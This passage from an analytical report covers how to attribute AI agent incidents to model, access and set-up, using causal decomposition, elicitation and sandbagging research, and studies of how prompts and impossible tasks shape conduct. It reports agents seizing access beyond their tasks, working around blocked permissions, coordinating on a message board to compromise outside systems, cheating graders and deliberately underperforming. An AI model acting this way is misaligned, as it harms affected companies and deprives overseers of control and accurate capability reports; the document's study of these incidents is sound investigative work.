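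Suppose the engineers instead rebuild the system in an isolated copy and run each combination of model and account 10,000 times. They count an incident whenever the agent deletes data it should have kept. These invented rates are the result:

| | Narrow access | Wide access |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.1% | 2% |
| New model | 0.5% | 12% |

The two changes together raised the rate by 11.9 percentage points. The engineers count the changes in the order they happened. The new model raised the rate from 0.1% to 0.5%, or 0.4 points, and the wide account then added 11.5 points. The administrator counts the account first. It raises the old model's rate from 0.1% to 2%, or 1.9 points, which leaves 10 points for the new model. Both calculations are correct, and both add up to 11.9 points.

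Banks face the same difficulty when they explain why a forecast changed from one quarter to the next. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) calls replacing the inputs step by step a "walk", and warns that the order can materially change the amount credited to each input. *Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes* (2022) calls this dependence on order a source of arbitrariness.

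The disagreement comes from the *interaction*, the part of the rise that appears only when both changes are present. Wide access alone adds 1.9 points and the new model alone adds 0.4. Together they add 11.9, so the interaction is the remaining 9.6. *Attributing Effects to Interactions* (VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2014) gives the standard formula, which here is 12 − 2 − 0.5 + 0.1. Counting two changes one at a time assigns the whole interaction to the one counted second. An investigator who counts changes in the order they were made will therefore tend to blame whoever made the last one.

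A common remedy is to average the results over every possible order. This average is called the *Shapley value*, after Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it in 1953 for dividing the gains of a cooperative game among its players. Access gets the average of 1.9 and 11.5, which is 6.7 points. The model gets the average of 10 and 0.4, which is 5.2. With two factors, this method splits the interaction equally between them. *Why did the distribution change?* (2021) uses the Shapley value to explain changes in an average by changes in the mechanisms behind it, and *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (2026) describes the same averaging in the search for root causes. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* discusses the version used in epidemiology, called average attributable fractions.

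Averaging removes the dependence on order, and the shares still sum to the whole rise. But splitting the interaction equally is a convention about fairness, and more runs of the system would give the engineers no evidence that half of those 9.6 points belongs to the administrator.

### How economists split a wage gap

Economists have worked on a similar problem since the 1970s. The *Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition* divides the difference in average pay between two groups, such as men and women, into parts. *The Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition for linear regression models* (Jann, 2008) describes a three-part form, made up of differences in characteristics such as education, differences in the pay associated with those characteristics, and an interaction between the two. For the retailer, access corresponds to education, and the model determines how much damage a given level of access leads to.

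With the old system as the reference, the three parts are 1.9 for access, 0.4 for the model and 9.6 for their interaction. With the new system as the reference, access is 11.5 and the model is 10, and the interaction of 9.6 is subtracted. Ronald Oaxaca called the choice of reference an "index number problem". One solution Jann lists is to average the two groups' coefficients, which here gives 6.7 for access and 5.2 for the model, the same as the Shapley figures.

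In 1955, the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a decomposition for differences between rates. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, found that her method and the Oaxaca-Blinder method give the same result only in special circumstances. They do in the retailer's case, because the outcome is yes or no and the factors are simple categories.

Jann points out that the unexplained part of a pay gap, which researchers often read as discrimination, also includes the effect of anything they didn't observe. Similarly, if someone doubled the agent's reasoning budget on Monday and didn't write it down, the new model's share will include the budget's effect.

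### Points or multiples

The figures so far are in percentage points, but the rates can also be compared as multiples. Wide access multiplies the old model's rate by 20 and the new model's by 24. The new model multiplies the rate by 5 with narrow access and by 6 with wide access. If the two effects simply multiplied, the combined rise would be 100-fold (20 × 5), but the actual rise is 120-fold. On a logarithmic scale, where equal multiples count equally, averaging over both orders attributes about 65% of the rise to access and about 35% to the model. The interaction accounts for about 4% of the rise on this scale, compared with 81% in percentage points.

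Smoking and asbestos are a real example of the same effect. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, use data in which the risk of lung cancer was 0.11% for people with neither exposure, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.5% with both. The joint effect is well above the sum of the separate effects but below their product, so the interaction is positive on the additive scale and negative on the multiplicative scale. They add that two factors that both have an effect must interact on at least one of these scales. Readers therefore learn very little from a report that the model and its access "interacted" unless it names the scale.

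For deciding where to act, VanderWeele and Knol recommend looking at differences in risk. Asbestos multiplies the risk more for non-smokers than for smokers, but removing it from smokers' homes first would save more lives. For the retailer, narrowing access would prevent 19 incidents per 1,000 runs with the old model and 115 with the new one, even though the multiples, 20 and 24, are close.

The logarithmic result is also more sensitive to sampling error. The 0.1% rate is based on about 10 deletions in 10,000 runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Across that range, the leftover multiple varies from 0.6 to 2.2, so the interaction on the logarithmic scale could be clearly negative or clearly positive, while the 9.6-point figure barely changes.

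The small logarithmic interaction doesn't show that the model and the account work through separate mechanisms. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a set of medical reporting guidelines, cautions that neither an additive nor a multiplicative pattern points to a particular biological mechanism. The same caution applies to software.

### How likely each change was to have been necessary

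We can also apply the four rates to Tuesday's deletion. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2000) studies the *probability of necessity*, the probability that an event would not have happened without a factor, given that both occurred. Under two assumptions, it equals one minus the ratio of the event's rate without the factor to its rate with the factor. That gives about 96% for access (1 − 0.5/12) and about 83% for the model (1 − 2/12).

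These percentages add up to 179% because deletions that needed both changes count in full towards each. In 1,000 runs with the new model and the wide account, 120 end in a deletion. On the same assumptions, 5 of those deletions would have happened with narrow access, and 20 would have happened with the old model. At least one deletion is in both groups, because it would have happened even without either change. The two groups therefore cover between 20 and 24 deletions, and the other 96 to 100 needed both changes. The lower figure, 96 per 1,000 runs, equals the interaction of 9.6 points, so the interaction is the smallest possible share of runs with a deletion that needed both changes.

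The same thing happens in public health. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, notes that when researchers calculate the share of a disease due to each risk factor one at a time, the shares usually add up to more than 100%. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* adds that this can happen even when the exposures have no synergy.

One of the two assumptions is that there is no *confounding*, meaning that no other factor that affects the outcome differs between the groups. The engineers' experiment satisfies this assumption because they chose which runs got which account. Figures from ordinary logs might violate it. For example, if administrators tend to give wide accounts to the agents with the messiest records, the mess causes some of the extra deletions.

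The other assumption is *monotonicity*, which here means that neither change ever prevents a deletion. This is doubtful for both. A more capable model might avoid a clumsy clean-up command that the old one would have run. An agent with a narrow account might look for a way around it, as some of OpenAI's agents did when their tasks were blocked. Tian and Pearl show that if monotonicity fails but there is still no confounding, the formula gives a minimum. The probability that access was necessary is then at least 96%, and the probability that the model was necessary is at least 83%. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows how even incomplete knowledge of the causal structure can tighten such bounds.

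Courts have often used a simpler rule, treating a factor as responsible if it more than doubles the risk. That corresponds to a probability of necessity above 50%, the "more probable than not" standard. The new model multiplies the risk by 6 and the wide account multiplies it by 24, so both would count as responsible under this rule.

### When the agent obtains the access itself

In the calculations so far, a person decided which account the agent had. But when an agent obtains access for itself, as OpenAI's agents did, access becomes a *mediator*, a step through which a cause produces its effect. The model's capability produces the access, which makes the harm possible.

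Suppose the administrator never widened the account's access, but the settings file with the master password was already there. The old model never uses the password. The new model finds and uses it in 20% of its runs, which gives it wide access. If access obtained this way affects the incident rate as much as access the administrator grants, the new model's incident rate is 0.5% in four-fifths of its runs and 12% in the rest, or 2.8% overall. The old model's rate is 0.1%, so replacing the model adds 2.7 percentage points even though the account's permissions haven't changed.

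An engineer who wants a fair comparison might remove the password from the test copy, so that both models keep the same narrow access. The difference between them is then 0.4 points. That is the right answer for a system where the models have no way to widen their access, but this system had one. Holding access fixed therefore leaves out part of what made the new model more dangerous, which accounts for 2.3 of the 2.7 points.

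Of the hidden 2.3 points, 0.38 come from gaining wide access alone, because giving the old model that access in 20% of its runs would have raised its rate by that much. The other 1.92 points arise because the new model both gains wide access and does more damage once it has it.

This finer split is less certain than the total. A model may be most persistent in the runs where it searches through settings files, and persistence could also make deletion more likely. If so, the true rate would be above 2.8%, and some of the apparent effect of access would be an effect of persistence. The engineers can avoid part of this problem by comparing the two models with the password in place and again with it removed. The difference between the two comparisons shows how much of the new model's effect depends on the password being there, whatever the reason.

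The password is also a but-for cause of most of the deletions that followed its use. Finding that the model obtained its own access doesn't clear the person who left the password in the file.

### Propensity as a third factor

The new model may differ from the old one in both capability and propensity. To separate the two, the engineers would need two hybrids, one with the new skills and the old habits, and one with the old skills and the new habits. Suppose they could build both and got these rates:

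| Capability | Propensity | Narrow access | Wide access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 0.1% | 2% |
| New | Old | 0.2% | 3% |
| Old | New | 0.2% | 6% |
| New | New | 0.5% | 12% |

Three changes can happen in six orders. Averaging over all six gives 5.9 points to access, 3.75 to propensity and 2.25 to capability. Most of the model's contribution now appears to come from its propensity, which the two-factor table could not show.

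The ranking has also flipped, although none of the original four rates has changed. With two factors, access got 6.7 points and the model got 5.2. With three, the model's two parts total 6.0 and access gets 5.9. The averaging treats each listed factor as a separate player, so splitting one factor in two can move points away from the others. A vendor and a customer in a dispute would each have a reason to argue about how many factors to list.

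Real hybrids would be rough approximations. Engineers could instruct the new model to be as cautious as the old one, or fine-tune the old model to be bolder, but either step might change the model's skill as well as its conduct. A tendency to do something also may not show up in a model that can't do it.

### Whether the shares mean anything

Levine argues that when several forces together produce an outcome, trying to divide up the causality is meaningless. She takes this point from the statistician Oscar Kempthorne, who made it in 1978 about separating nature from nurture. The retailer's figures support her argument, because access accounts for 16%, 56%, 65% or 97% of the same rise depending on the order and the scale, and no further measurement would show which figure is right.

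Shapley shares are useful if the retailer and the model's vendor have to split the cost of restoring the database, because the shares add up to 100% and don't depend on who acted last. But they don't predict the effect of any fix, since nothing the retailer can do to either factor will lower the rate by 6.7 or 5.2 points.

The four rates predict how many incidents each change would prevent. The current system has 120 incidents per 1,000 runs. Going back to the narrow account would prevent 115 of them, and going back to the old model would prevent 100. Doing both would prevent 119, so once the account is narrow, going back to the old model would prevent only four more. The retailer can weigh those four incidents against the benefits of the new model without deciding which factor was to blame for the interaction.

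Levine says that predictions like these require someone to specify the intervention. Reducing obesity through diet would affect deaths differently from reducing it through liposuction, so "the effect of removing obesity" has no single value. "Narrowing access" is just as vague. If the retailer removes the wide account but leaves the password in the settings file, the new model's rate falls only to about 2.8%, not to the 0.5% in the table. The engineers should therefore test the exact fix they plan to make, with the rest of the system as it is.

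An investigator who can publish only one thing should publish the four rates, with the number of runs behind each. Investigators seldom have all four for a real incident. In AISI's comparison, for instance, every model had an open connection, so it provides only the wide-access rates.

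## How much more can the same model do with better tools, scaffolds and running time?

A test score depends on the scaffold, the tools, the running time and the number of attempts as well as the model, so a low score may only mean that the test setup limited the model. This matters in incident investigations because engineers who blame a new model often say that the old one couldn't have done it, and they usually cite an earlier test score as proof.

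Suppose nobody at the retailer had widened the database account, and the new model got in with the master password from the settings file. In spring, the vendor had tested the old model on 100 tasks of this kind, and it succeeded at 10. That test used a basic scaffold, one attempt per task and a limit of a million *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In autumn, the vendor tested the new model with a better scaffold and a limit of ten million tokens, and it succeeded at 60. When an engineer later ran the old model in the autumn set-up, it succeeded at 45, so the retailer had been wrong to attribute the whole improvement to the new model.

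The agent that did the damage was also running in the autumn set-up, so the relevant comparison is 45 against 60. Under the assumptions behind the probability of necessity, the chance that a successful break-in needed the new model drops from 83% (1 − 10/60) to 25% (1 − 45/60). The new model no longer comes close to doubling the risk, the threshold courts have often used.

The old model's extra 35 points are part of its *elicitation gap*, the difference between what a model scores in a test and what it can do in a set-up that brings out its full ability. The whole gap could be larger, because a third set-up might have taken the old model to 55. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, traces the idea to Apollo Research, METR and AISI. It describes a capability claim that leaves out the set-up as "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

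### How testers bring out what a model can do

Elicitation starts with choosing a scaffold. One of the simplest, ReAct, is a loop in which the model takes an action, receives the result and chooses the next action. In METR's more elaborate Triframe, before each action, one copy of the model generates advice on strategy, several generate possible actions, and others rate those actions. Trying more than one scaffold helps because the best one differs between models. In preliminary measurements, METR (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe.

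Next, the agent needs the tools the task requires, such as a command line, a file editor or a web browser, in a format the model can use reliably. The testers then adjust the prompts and tools until the agent works well. They should do this on tasks that are not in the test, or they may build the answers into the scaffold. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that a scaffold supplied with one customer-service benchmark contained examples from the benchmark, and they had to discard runs they had already paid for.

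The testers then raise the token budget until the success rate stops rising. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) found that small amounts of computing power could substantially improve hacking agents. It recommends that evaluators raise such settings until results stop improving, and show that they have done so.

They also need to run each task several times, because a model that fails once may succeed on the next attempt. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) counts a task as within a model's reach only if at least two independent attempts solve it, to exclude one-off lucky successes. That standard suits a benchmark, but it may be too strict for an incident, which can result from a single lucky success. About 1,200 agents used the message board in the OpenAI case. If that many agents worked independently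 and each had a 0.1% chance of finding a way in, the chance that at least one would find it is about 70%.

Finally, someone has to read the failed runs, because some failures will be spurious. METR found that its scoring code had rejected correct answers for containing spaces or line breaks. Kapoor and colleagues found that, on three benchmarks, agents had run into an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of failed tasks, though the obstacle didn't necessarily cause the failure. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) graded the work from 81 coding runs that had hit a time limit and found that 22 had already produced a correct fix.

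Successes can also be spurious. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) initially let coding agents use the web. In 71% of the early runs with DeepSeek and Qwen models, the agent downloaded the published fix from GitHub. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off network access.

None of these steps has a clear stopping point. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that there is always some way to improve a model's performance. It suggests aiming for the score that a motivated bad actor could reach with a comparable amount of work, but leaves open how much effort is enough. An incident investigator has a clearer minimum, which is to give the old model everything the agent in the incident had.

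### What the first studies found

Researchers knew by 2023 that a finished model could improve a great deal without another full round of training. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed five types of technique: tool use, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among several candidate answers, and generating better data. They estimated how much extra training computation would have produced the same improvement as each technique. Most were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training computation, and some to more than a twentyfold increase, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The review included no new experiments, and it probably overstates the techniques' benefits because researchers tend to publish the ones that work.

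METR (2024) measured the gains from further training and better scaffolding on 195 moderately easy tasks that its staff had not used while building their agents. With a basic scaffold, the raw version of GPT-4 succeeded about 5% of the time. The version that OpenAI released in June 2023, after further training to follow instructions and act as an assistant, succeeded 30% of the time. METR then spent considerable effort improving the scaffold. It added tools, and in the most advanced version the agent generated eight possible actions at each step and took the one scored highest by a second model, which was trained on 8,947 human ratings. These changes raised the success rate from 30% to 38%, a gain that was not statistically significant.

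Strictly speaking, OpenAI's further training produced a different model, so the gain for an unchanged model was only the 8 points. METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to improve a model dramatically once its developer has trained it competently to act as an agent. It is much easier to make one worse, and two popular open-source scaffolds performed noticeably worse than METR's basic one with the same model.

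### Running time

In METR's 2024 tests, the agents' performance had levelled off by 500,000 tokens per task. Recent models can benefit from far more. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, describes tests with Irregular, the company that built the environments in the Anthropic incidents. AISI gave models up to 50 million tokens per attempt, with a tool that condensed the earlier part of a run so the agent could keep going. For about 8% of the tasks, the agents succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. The average run at the highest limit cost only around $10.

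AISI's later post, *More compute, more capability*, expresses the effect as a *time horizon*. This is the length of task that a model completes with a given reliability (here 80%), measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon on hacking tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. AISI had previously estimated that this horizon was doubling every 4.7 months with the smaller budget. At that rate, a sevenfold increase takes about 13 months. An investigator who overlooked the larger budget could mistake its effect for a year's progress in models.

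A test with a small budget can understate the old model's ability, but it can also hide a real difference between the old model and the new one. AISI found that newer models gain more from a large budget than older ones do, and that progress over the past year looks about 60% faster at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. In the retailer's case, the two models might have scored 10 and 13 in the spring set-up, and the engineers would have seen little reason to worry about the replacement.

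These results are relevant to Joshua Saxe's view that a routine kind of test reached real systems because the models were better. Some of the ExploitGym agents also had unusually large reasoning budgets, and AISI's evidence suggests that better models and longer running time would each have increased the other's effect.

Extra running time doesn't help everywhere. McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at AISI, tested six models on five benchmarks outside hacking, using the same simple scaffold throughout. They compared the score at the top of the usual published budget with the score at a larger one:

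| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (clinical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

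Part of the pattern arises because testers already run the two software benchmarks with large budgets, so most of the gain has happened before the comparison begins. AISI reports an improvement of about 25% on these two benchmarks between 1 million and 10 million tokens. HealthBench differs because all six models levelled off within 16,000 tokens.

Repeated attempts help more when the model gets feedback. In one version of the experiment, McFadyen and colleagues told the model whether each answer was right and let it try again. Repeated attempts then added 25 points on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 9 without this feedback. Hacking provides this kind of feedback automatically, because an attacker can see whether a password works. That may be why all ten models in the team's capture-the-flag data were still improving at 50 million tokens. When such a model fails with a smaller token budget,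 the failure is weak evidence of what it could do with a larger one.

Kapoor and colleagues found that a higher reasoning setting left accuracy the same or lower in 21 of 36 comparisons. This seems to conflict with AISI's result, but the two studies tested different things. The higher setting let the model think for longer before a step, whereas AISI let the agent work for longer and recover from its mistakes. For Anthropic's models, the higher setting was also only 4,096 tokens of reasoning. The models were from 2025 or earlier, and AISI says that older models often got little from extra budget because they lost track of their work.

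### Scaffolds and tools

Published estimates of the scaffold's effect range from almost nothing to nearly 48 points. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites the largest figure from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, where one model's score on a set of software repairs varied by that much between scaffolds. It also cites results from SWE-Bench Pro, where Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Anthropic's own scaffold, Claude Code. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) analysed the public leaderboard of a related benchmark, SWE-bench. Among models that appeared with at least two scaffolds, the median gap between the best and worst scores was 15.6 points. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which appeared with nine scaffolds, the gap was 29.8 points.

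Controlled comparisons of well-built scaffolds mostly find much smaller differences. METR expected sceptics to object that its simple scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, understated what the models could do, so in February 2026 it tested Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, OpenAI's equivalent. When METR repeatedly resampled its results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) found that success rates differed by at most 8 percentage points between scaffolds, while the number of tokens used differed fortyfold.

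Some of the disagreement is noise. Liu and Han ran seven models in three scaffolds and, unlike most earlier researchers, also reran the same combinations unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold typically altered the outcome of 13% of the tasks, and so did an identical rerun. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), one unchanged combination scored 73% and then 87%, a difference of two tasks out of 15. Comparing the best and worst of many scaffolds can exaggerate the differences, because the gap tends to grow with the number of scaffolds even if they are equally good.

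How much a scaffold helps depends largely on whether it removes an obstacle that was holding the model back. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, changed a scaffold so that it shortened old tool results as the model's working space filled up and stepped in when the agent repeated itself or stalled. With only 20,480 tokens of working space, the model's complete solutions rose from 43 to 72 out of 169. A model with plenty of space would have had less to gain.

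Liu and Han found a similar obstacle behind one of their few clear effects. With one Qwen model, the OpenCode scaffold scored 8 to 9 points below the other two. The lower scores coincided with replies that stopped at a length limit, which OpenCode didn't ask the model to continue. But with a DeepSeek model, OpenCode scored 14 points above one of the others on the hardest tasks. Liu and Han also cite a comparison in which a scaffold's score rose from 19.1% to 73.4% when the researchers connected it to the benchmark properly, which is evidence about the connection rather than the model.

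Which scaffold works better can also depend on the task. Arjmandi ran Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's scaffold and in a neutral one, and the two scored about the same on average. Anthropic's scaffold scored 9 points lower on repairs to existing software but almost 24 points higher on programming-contest problems. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the data, and there were only 19 contest problems, so the pattern needs to be tested again.

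Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, preregistered the prediction that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds, then tested five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of general research and office tasks. The prediction failed at the harder level. Opus 4.7, the strongest of the three Anthropic models, succeeded 56% of the time in its worst scaffold and 84% in its best, while GPT-5.5 varied by only 6 points. The 28-point gap for Opus excludes runs affected by a software fault, and it falls to 14 points if those runs are counted as failures. The simplest scaffold also had a different set of tools from the other two, which may explain part of the gap.

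For an investigator, whether the old set-up contained a serious obstacle matters more than whether the scaffold changed. Swapping one mature scaffold for another will seldom explain why a model succeeds at something it had always failed at. Enlarging its working space, adding a missing tool or repairing a connection could easily explain it. However, nearly all of these comparisons involve ordinary software and office work, and nobody has shown that the differences between mature scaffolds are also small when the task is breaking into computers.

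### Splitting the score between model and scaffold

Several studies from 2026 try to measure how much of the variation in agents' scores comes from the model and how much from everything else. The basic method is to run every model in every scaffold several times. *MedicalHarness* (2026) divides the variation in the results into four parts: the model, the scaffold, their interaction, and the differences between repeated runs. It defines the "harness share" as the scaffold's part plus the interaction. A reader could just as well add the interaction to the model's part, which would shrink the harness share without any change in the data. The retailer's engineers and administrator faced the same choice over the 9.6 points.

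The shares also depend on which models and scaffolds the researchers included. *Coding Agents Have Converged* fitted separate effects for each, and found a range of 47.9 points across seven models and 37.6 points across ten scaffolds. Adding one very weak model to the leaderboard would have widened the range for models without changing how much the scaffolds mattered. Such figures therefore don't carry over to an incident that involved two particular models and one particular change of scaffold.

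Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, ask a more useful question: would a ranking of models survive a change of scaffold? Their measure of reliability runs from 0 to 1. In simplified notation, it is

M ÷ (M + T/t + S/s + R/(t × s))

where M is the variance due to lasting differences between models, T is the variance from models doing better on some tasks than others, S is the variance from models suiting some scaffolds better than others, and R is the remaining noise. The small letters are the numbers of tasks (t) and scaffolds (s) in the test. More tasks shrink the terms with T and R but leave S/s as it was. If S is as large as M and the testers use only one scaffold, reliability can never exceed 0.5, however many tasks they add. With four scaffolds, the ceiling is 0.8.

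On nine benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues found that the tests ranked combinations of model and scaffold very reliably, with scores of 0.935 to 0.994. Reliability for the underlying models was only 0.148 to 0.841, and adding similar tasks, however many, would have raised it by at most about 0.1. So a leaderboard may be good evidence that the retailer's new agent is better than its old one, but poor evidence that the underlying model is better. In a similar analysis of safety tests, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) estimated reliability at 0.25, with a very wide margin of error.

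The formula leaves out the average effect of each scaffold because a scaffold that helps every model equally doesn't change their ranking. This works only if all the models ran in the same scaffolds. If the old model ran in one scaffold and the new model in another, as in the vendor's spring and autumn tests, the measured difference between the models includes the full effect of changing the scaffold.

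*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) also varies what the agent knows about its task, which few of the other studies do. It ran 432 configurations five times each. Differences between identical runs made up about 54% of the variation in scores, and task information had a larger effect than the choice of model on every task. In the Hugging Face attack, some agents began with a working route and a list of credentials that others had posted. An older model tested without that information would face a much harder problem, so its failure wouldn't show that it lacked the ability to do what the later agents did.

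### Models that hold back

A model may also score low because it isn't trying, which evaluators call *sandbagging* when it is deliberate. If the old model held back in its test and the new one didn't, the new one will seem to have gained an ability that both had. Researchers study this by training models to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) found that fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover the hidden ability, and that reinforcement learning (rewarding the model for good answers) often worked too but was less dependable. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that writing the opening of the model's answer for it recovers part of the ability, without training or knowledge of the password.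 *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) widened the range of test cases to 48 models that underperform for four different reasons, from a simple instruction to changes in the model's internal workings. All of these cases are artificial, and *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that a model that holds back because of goals it has developed, or because it has reasoned its way to doing so, may be harder to unlock than one with a password. Fine-tuning is therefore a sensible check on an old model that fails suspiciously often, but a model that still fails after fine-tuning may still be sandbagging.

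### Before calling a capability new

The investigator should first define the capability narrowly. "Hacking" is too broad, because AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of individual tasks even as average scores rise. For the retailer, the capability might be finding a stored password and recognising which database it opens. The investigator should then tell the model directly to do this. If the old model is only asked to tidy records and never touches the password, the result could reflect either its ability or its propensity.

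The old model then runs in a copy of the incident's set-up, with the same scaffold, tools, working space and token budget, and any notes or credentials that the agent received from others. The new model runs in the same copy as a control. If it can't repeat what it did in the incident, the copy is missing something, and the old model's failures there don't show that it lacks the ability. Safeguards and refusals need to be handled the same way for both models, or a refusal by one of them will look like inability.

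If the old model succeeds even once by a genuine route, the capability isn't new. The new model may still be far more reliable, which can matter as much for the risk, but that is a separate finding that requires success rates for both models. If the old model fails every time, the investigator has to give it a scaffold known to suit it, tune the prompts on separate tasks, raise the budget until the success rate levels off, and check the failed runs for crashes and scoring errors. If it then succeeds, it had the ability but needed more help than was available in the incident. The new model could still be a but-for cause of the incident, even though its capability was not new.

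If the old model fails all of a hundred attempts, its true success rate could still be up to about 3%. A hundred runs are therefore enough to distinguish it from a new model that succeeds 60% of the time, but not from one that succeeds only 2% of the time. No such test can establish that the old model couldn't have done it, so the report should give the result with its conditions. For example, it could say that the old model failed 100 times out of 100, in two scaffolds, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt and the same notes, while the new model succeeded 60 times.

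## How much do instructions, task design and safeguards change an agent's conduct?

An agent's set-up affects what it chooses to do as well as what it can do. To measure the effect on conduct, researchers keep the same model, change its instructions, its task or the software around it, and count how often the agent misbehaves over many fresh runs. A large change in that count makes the set-up a plausible cause of an incident, even if the model is new.

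### OpenAI's test of its production set-up

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built an evaluation that measures how often a model compromises systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI compared a short, general-purpose system prompt like the one the agents had in July with the scaffold and system prompt from one of its products. In preliminary experiments, the product's set-up could cut the tendency to less than 1% of its original level.

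The technical report names the product as ChatGPT in one passage and as Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a few pages later. OpenAI's companion post names ChatGPT. One passage in the report gives the reduction as "over 100x" and the other as a fall to less than one per cent of the original level, which is equivalent, so they may describe one experiment or two similar ones. Anyone repeating the test would need to know which, because the report describes only the Codex prompt, which encourages the model to stay within bounds and prevent harmful actions.

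OpenAI changed the scaffold and the prompt together, so the result can't show how much each contributed. The prompt may account for the whole drop. The product's scaffold may also offer fewer tools or end long runs sooner, which would give agents fewer chances to break out whatever their instructions were. Or the prompt may work well only in the scaffold OpenAI wrote it for. Running the product's prompt in the test scaffold and the test prompt in the product's scaffold would separate these possibilities.

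OpenAI doesn't give the original rate or the number of runs. It says the tendency "can" fall this far, which may describe the best result rather than the typical one. It also doesn't name the model it tested. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), based on six days' work at OpenAI's offices, estimates that IM1 powered about 95% of the agents in the attack. But OpenAI stopped all use of IM1 on 25 July, so the tests involved another model unless OpenAI ran them within days of discovering the attack.

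Even a hundredfold drop might not have prevented the attack. According to METR, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym from 7 July. If 5% of 20,000 agents would otherwise have compromised a system, the product's set-up would have cut the number from 1,000 to 10. In July, one agent's discovery could give hundreds of others a way in, although agents with the product's prompt might have been less willing to use it.

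### Impossible tasks and long runs

OpenAI's main evidence that impossible tasks contributed to the attack comes from the agents' message board. The 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 22% of ExploitGym's 898 tasks but 93% of the tasks agents discussed there. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

METR describes how agents that get stuck on a task come to find each other. The agent that started the main message board had concluded that the software flaw it was supposed to use could not reveal the answer, and its first message asked for ideas. Agents in that position often try to download other versions of the target software or look for instructions online, which leads them to the package store, where they find the other agents.

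The 93% figure is a correlation, because OpenAI did not make the same task possible for some agents and impossible for others. Unsolved tasks may involve different kinds of software from solved ones. An agent that can't solve its task also has more time to find the board, because it keeps running, while an agent that solves its task stops. Agents with the same task formed teams, so a few tasks could generate a lot of discussion. The figure measures discussion of tasks rather than attacks on a company, so it doesn't show what share of the attackers had unsolved tasks.

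OpenAI's 22% is the share of tasks that were unsolved, which may also differ from the share that are impossible. METR reports that the benchmark's creators think 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw, well above OpenAI's figure. One possible explanation is that OpenAI's grader accepted a correct answer however the agent got it, so some impossible tasks may count as solved because a model cheated on them.

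*ImpossibleBench* (2025) comes closer to the missing experiment. It makes tasks from two coding benchmarks impossible, so that a model can pass the tests only by exploiting them, and runs the tasks in a minimal scaffold and a fuller one. On one benchmark, the fuller scaffold allows 25 turns instead of 10, so any difference could come from the extra turns. On the other, both scaffolds allow 50 turns, so the turn limit can't explain a difference.

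OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to take part in the message board when they used more reasoning effort. This evidence is somewhat stronger because OpenAI gave the agents a range of reasoning budgets. But if the comparison uses the tokens that agents spent, taking part could have caused the higher token use, since reading and answering thousands of messages takes a lot of tokens.

A longer run also gives an agent more opportunities to take unsanctioned actions, even if its willingness stays the same. If an agent has a 1% chance of finding and joining the board in each hour, it has a 38% chance of doing so within 48 hours. But OpenAI says that agents turned to more out-of-bounds methods as they kept working, which a constant hourly chance wouldn't explain. Investigators can check whether the rate changes by counting unsanctioned actions in each hour of the run. If it rises, the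 longer run is changing the agent's conduct as well as giving it more opportunities.

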